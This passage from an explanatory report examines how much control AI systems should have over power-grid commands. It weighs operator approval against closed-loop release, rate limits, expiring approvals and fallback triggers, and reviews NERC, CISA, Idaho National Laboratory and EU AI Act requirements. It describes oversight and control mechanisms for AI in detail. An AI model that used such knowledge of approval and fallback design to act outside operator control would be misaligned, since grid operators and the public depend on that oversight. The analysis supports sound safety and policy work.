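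### The dispute over keeping approval

The strongest reason to have an operator approve commands is that the operator may have information the model doesn't. A crew may have just phoned to report a stuck switch, or the operator may remember that a line's rating is out of date. Suppose a release check passes three of ten unsafe commands, and an operator catches half of the unsafe commands that reach the screen. If their mistakes are unrelated, one or two unsafe commands get through. If the check passed all three because of a wrong rating and the operator's screen shows the same rating, all three may get through. Approval therefore helps most when the operator has a separate source of information and time to use it.

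Accountability is another reason for human review. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that shows the likely effect of each suggested action and leaves the final decision to the operator, to preserve human control and accountability. The assistant produces its suggestions in under three seconds, which leaves the operator time to review them. Supporters of closed-loop operation can reply that a utility could instead hold the people who set the software's limits accountable. Blaming a dispatcher for approving a bad command also doesn't prevent the next one, particularly if the dispatcher had to approve 200 commands that day.

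One argument for letting software release some commands without a person's approval is that grid software already does. AGC has done so for decades, and NSTAR let its restoration software do so after operators had validated its plans. If a command is small, easy to reverse and has passed a physical check, a person's approval may add little. Having to approve hundreds of such commands could also make operators less attentive to the few that matter. Automating routine work could give them more time for difficult cases.

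One objection is that AGC and restoration software follow rules that engineers wrote for a narrow job, while a language model can fail in ways nobody predicted. Software can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Limits on the type and size of commands only partly address these risks. Evidence from live grids is also missing. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a simulated grid, where a learned controller proposes an action, a safety program simulates it one step ahead, and the system carries out either that action or a corrected version.

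Another objection is that operators may lose track of the grid if software does most of their work. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), a study of industrial process control, found that decision support improved performance and reduced workload, but that operators could become less aware of the situation as they came to depend on the support. This also weakens the case for having operators approve an AI system's commands, because the operators in that study received advice and still made the decisions.

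On this evidence, a utility would do better to set approval rules by type of command than to use one rule for all commands. Users of Anthropic's coding tool rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval and 3% of single commands, which suggests that people examine a whole plan more carefully. An operator could approve a plan to reduce the load on one line by moving up to 100 MW between two named power stations in the next 20 minutes, and software could then check each setpoint before releasing it. Opening a transmission line or disconnecting customers would still need separate approval. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

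### Rate limits and expiring permissions

A rate limit restricts how much an AI system can change in a given time. A utility can base it on how large a mistake the rest of the grid could absorb. If AGC has 150 MW of reserve available, a combined limit of 100 MW in any half hour for all the AI systems in the area would let AGC restore the balance even if every change were wrong. The limit has to cover all the systems together because five systems with separate 100 MW limits could exceed the reserve. It wouldn't protect individual lines, so the power-flow check is still needed.

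An operator's approval should expire because the grid changes. Suppose an operator approves opening one of two parallel lines when each carries 55 MW. The other line would then carry 110 MW, below its 120 MW rating. If the command goes out 20 minutes later, when each line carries 70 MW, the remaining line would carry 140 MW and be overloaded. In the assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built, an approval works once, only for the exact action the operator saw, and expires after five minutes by default. Demand can change considerably in five minutes, so a version for the grid should also repeat the power-flow calculation immediately before sending the command.

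A command can have an end time. If an AI system lowers a battery's output for 30 minutes and then fails, the battery can return to its normal schedule without another message. An end time isn't suitable for every command, because a line that automatically returned to service after 30 minutes could kill someone working on it.

### Falling back to conventional control

A utility also has to decide when to take control away from the AI system. Reasonable triggers include old measurements, a failed release check, a lost connection and repeated refusals of its commands. Anthropic's coding tool returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A control room would need to choose its own limits, but having them is useful because a run of refusals suggests that either the AI system or the network model is wrong.

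Blocking a command isn't always safe. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW is carrying 110 MW, and the AI system proposes a command that would reduce this to 103 MW. TwinGridShield's release rule blocks the command because 103 MW is still above the limit, so the line stays at 110 MW. A practical check needs another rule for when the grid is already outside its limits, such as allowing a command that reduces an overload without creating a problem elsewhere. If the AI system can't find such a command, a conventional dispatch program or an operator has to act before the line overheats.

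The conventional controller must be ready to take over at any time. For generation, automatic generation control (AGC) can keep running while the AI system only suggests changes to the dispatch. For voltage on a feeder, local controllers can return to their fixed settings, preferably one step at a time so that the taps and capacitors don't all move at once. The fallback shouldn't depend on the same server or measurements as the AI system, or one fault could disable both.

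Operators need a list of the AI system's recent commands, including any still in progress. Otherwise they may repeat a change that is already under way or reverse one that the grid now depends on. They also need regular practice running the grid without the AI system. A utility can arrange this by switching the AI system off on quiet days, when a slow response would do little harm.

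## What the rules and official guidance require

Few of the safeguards described so far are legal requirements for AI systems. NERC's reliability standards are binding, and US regulators can fine a utility more than $1 million a day for breaking one, but the standards deal with people and conventional software. Guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is specific to AI but voluntary. The European Union has set binding duties for some AI used in electricity supply, but these duties won't apply until December 2027.

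### Who may operate the transmission grid

NERC standard TOP-001 makes each transmission operator, a company, responsible for keeping its part of the grid reliable. It must do this through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions, NERC's term for commands from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Another company that receives an Operating Instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. TOP-001 also sets deadlines, such as at most 30 minutes to bring a flow back within a limit that protects against cascading failures.

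PER-003 requires transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators to staff their real-time positions with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. NERC defines a system operator as an individual who operates the bulk electric system in real time, or directs its operation, from a control centre. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. An uncertified person may do the work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains responsible for it.

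A program can't hold a certificate, so it can't fill one of these positions. But PER-003 doesn't require a certified person to release each command. AGC sends setpoints all day without approval, and remedial action schemes disconnect generation automatically. NERC has standards for both. An AI system could release commands in the same way, with a certified operator on duty and the company responsible for the results. The standards don't forbid this, but they don't expressly permit it either.

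They also don't specify how much a company may delegate. In the earlier example of a line carrying 660 MW against a limit of 600 MW, an AI system that could move at most 100 MW of generation would look much like AGC. If software did all the redispatch and switching while one certified operator watched, the company would still have a certified person at the desk, but an auditor could reasonably ask whether that person was operating the grid.

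An Operating Instruction is by definition a command from operating personnel, so a setpoint that an AI system sends to another company's power station may not count as one. Read literally, TOP-001 would then not oblige the station to follow the setpoint, although a contract or market rule might. COM-002, the standard behind the practice of repeating instructions over the telephone, requires this only for spoken instructions between people.

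The rules are clearer about who is responsible for the outcome. If a command keeps a flow above one of the critical limits for 40 minutes, the company has broken TOP-001, whether a dispatcher or a program sent the command.

These standards also exclude local distribution, so an aggregator's staff don't need NERC certification, and a program that sends limits to 100,000 homes doesn't replace anyone who needs it. State regulators oversee distribution utilities, and New York has audited its utilities' use of AI.

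### Grid information and grid control in a cloud

The CIP standards treat information about a control system differently from the system itself, so the specialists who disagreed about whether the standards permit cloud software were both partly right. Since 1 January 2024, revised versions of CIP-004 and CIP-011 have let utilities store sensitive information about their control systems in the cloud, including information that could help an intruder, such as a list of device addresses with their security settings. CIP-011 now sets an objective rather than relying on designated storage locations, according to *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026), a presentation by Texas RE, the body that monitors compliance in Texas.

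Few utilities have used this freedom. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* attributes this to a lack of official guidance on how to comply.

Running a large control centre's EMS in a cloud is much harder. Alrich, a specialist in the CIP standards, warns in the post *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger companies can't put systems that monitor and operate the grid in a cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements. The difficulty is mostly in proving compliance. Energy Central explains that more than 100 requirements and sub-requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems, and a cloud provider can't supply the evidence for them.

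Folkerth (2026) points out in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that the requirements apply to programmable electronic devices, while a cloud provider sells services. Folkerth belongs to the team revising the rules, though he presents the views as his own. Under the requirements, for example, a utility must check for new security patches for its control systems at least every 35 days. In a cloud, an AI model might move from one server to another within a minute, and the utility owns neither.

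Low-impact control centres can already use the cloud. Folkerth reports that some small companies control their generators this way and are now growing past the 1,500 MW threshold for medium impact. An AI system they could run in the cloud today may therefore soon face the stricter rules.

### The proposed 100-series

NERC (2024) set up a project to make an allowance for other systems like the one it had made for stored information. The drafting team first tried to adapt the existing standards and add a new one, CIP-016. According to Folkerth, it dropped this approach in August 2025 because too many of the existing standards would have had to change. It now proposes a parallel set, the 100-series, which would leave the existing standards almost untouched.

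A utility would choose between the two sets of standards for each system, but any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new 100-series. For example, the EMS could stay under the existing standards while a cloud-hosted historian came under the 100-series. About 85 companies commented on the plan, mostly favourably. Many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely, and some asked for field trials before final approval.

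The new standards would state what a utility must achieve, such as controlling who has access, and let the utility choose how. The utility would describe its method and the cloud provider's responsibilities in a security plan, which a senior manager would approve at least once every 15 months. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the standards could affect audits and vendor contracts.

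NERC released informal drafts of four of the standards for comment from 8 July to 21 August 2026. The drafts create no obligations yet. In its summary *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), the training company HSI expected formal comments and a ballot later in the year. Folkerth had said in March that the team was aiming for September. Even if the ballot succeeds, the standards will need FERC's approval to become mandatory in the United States.

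The draft definition of a covered system matters most for AI. It includes any service whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm reliable operation within 15 minutes of when the service is needed. Backups don't count, so a utility couldn't exclude an AI system on the grounds that conventional software is ready to take over. A plausible reading for several kinds of AI system follows.

| AI system | Could misuse harm the grid within 15 minutes? | Covered? |
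|---|---|---|
| Reviews tomorrow's outage requests | Normally not, because the work starts hours later | Probably not |
| Filters alarms | Yes, if it hides one that needs an immediate response | Arguably |
| Recommends redispatch to an operator | Yes, if the operator quickly follows bad advice | Arguably |
| Releases setpoints to large power stations | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows a weakness of the time limit, since a wrong end date that the AI system overlooks could still lead to an overload the next day. Coverage would also impose only security duties, which don't prevent erroneous commands.

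### NERC's attention to AI

NERC has so far addressed AI through papers and reviews. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations advised the industry but didn't change any standard. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), which NERC published in January 2026, reviews the standards against new risks and lists AI and cloud use among those it had to consider.

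In a passage quoted by Folkerth, the Roadmap names AI as one of the main areas where companies are adopting cloud systems to support grid operations. Georgoulis writes in *CIP Roadmap* that the review also found that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems. These are also the systems companies can most easily run in a cloud today. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, acknowledged that operating conditions are changing faster than NERC develops standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

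### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on AI commands is in guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies published in December 2025. It covers all operational technology, including systems in factories and waterworks as well as grids. The agencies first ask operators to consider whether an established tool would do the job.

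They place predictive machine learning mainly at Purdue levels 0 to 3, where it can detect failing equipment or recommend actions to operators. They place language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, possibly working with data exported from the control network. A language model that sent commands through SCADA would be well outside this pattern, but the levels describe typical uses and don't prohibit others.

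The guidance's firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that language models can invent plausible but false information. How much this rules out on a grid depends on which decisions concern safety, which the guidance uses to mean physical harm to people or property. Deciding whether to re-energise a line where a crew may be working is clearly a safety decision, while scheduling a home battery to charge at a cheaper hour normally isn't. Relieving an overloaded line lies in between, because a mistake could damage the conductors or black out a hospital.

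For other decisions, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The word "limit" allows some closed-loop operation, and the guidance doesn't specify what size or type of command should require a person. It also relies on human review to catch errors, although the experiments on approval described earlier suggest that people often miss them.

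The agencies also prefer that utilities push data out to the AI system instead of giving it lasting access to the control network. Utilities can easily follow this advice if the system only makes recommendations. A utility that wanted the system to draft or release commands would have to depart from the advice or build a tightly controlled path back into that network.

The guidance recommends setting failure thresholds at which operators return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should keep practising the skills this requires, and incident plans should explain how to bypass the AI system. Logs should record the AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

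Utilities may also acquire AI unintentionally, since vendors now build it into equipment. The agencies tell buyers to require details of these features, ask whether they work without an internet connection, and keep the ability to switch them off. Testing should start on separate equipment and move to live systems only after good results. There are few standards to test against, because international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. The agencies also leave open whether current methods for explaining an AI system's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

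The document ends by stating that all actions taken under it are voluntary. In April 2026 CISA added a guide to zero trust for operational technology. Zero trust means that a system verifies each request, even one from inside the network. Like other access controls, it doesn't catch mistaken commands.

### Idaho's workbook for utilities

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-step method, developed at Idaho National Laboratory, for choosing between uses of AI such as an alarm assistant and a program that adjusts voltage. A utility identifies an operational problem, matches it to a possible use of AI, checks its own readiness, plans the project and selects safeguards.

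In the first step, the utility rates its current process from 1, where success depends on individuals, to 5, where the process continually improves. If two control-room shifts follow different undocumented switching procedures, the rating is 1 or 2. The workbook would then direct the utility to uses of AI that help establish a consistent process. Software that optimises switching would come later, once the utility has a settled process to optimise.

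The second step sorts uses of AI by the consequences of failure, from low to highest, and by whether the technology is ready now, emerging or still in the future. The utility then considers the risks before it examines its data, budget, staff and legal duties. It can complete this first phase in one session and stop there if the risks outweigh the benefit. The workbook treats AI throughout as an assistant to human judgement.

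Jones and colleagues support their caution by citing a figure that 95% of organisations get little or no measurable return from AI. It measures business results across many industries, so it is stronger evidence against buying AI without a clear purpose than of danger to the grid. Using the workbook is optional, and completing it doesn't give an AI system authority to send commands.

### Electricity under the EU AI Act

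The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introduction describes these components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. The introduction also excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

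An AI system that blocked dangerous switching commands would fit both descriptions. An AI system that balanced generation with demand is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger property, but the grid can't function without balancing, so the narrower description might exclude it. The introduction guides interpretation but isn't binding. As a result, an AI system that checks commands before their release could be high-risk, while the AI system that issues them might not be.

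The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they don't pose a significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A tool that checks whether outage requests are complete could qualify, but its developer would have to document why.

For a high-risk system, the developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, prepare technical documentation, and design the system to be accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the developer must also assess whether it conforms to the Act. The utility must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Both must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months, about twice the usual CIP minimum. If a malfunction causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,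 the developer must report it within two days of learning of it.

The people overseeing the system must be able to override or stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require them to approve every command. For some biometric identification systems, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for electricity. Closed-loop operation could therefore be lawful if people could supervise it effectively. That would be hard to show if the software acted before anyone could press the stop button, as CAISO's did in 2016. A separate EU regulation from 2017 requires transmission companies to train and certify the staff who run the grid in real time.

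The high-risk duties for electricity were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs an AI safety component in the summer of 2027 might therefore operate it for years without having to meet the duties.
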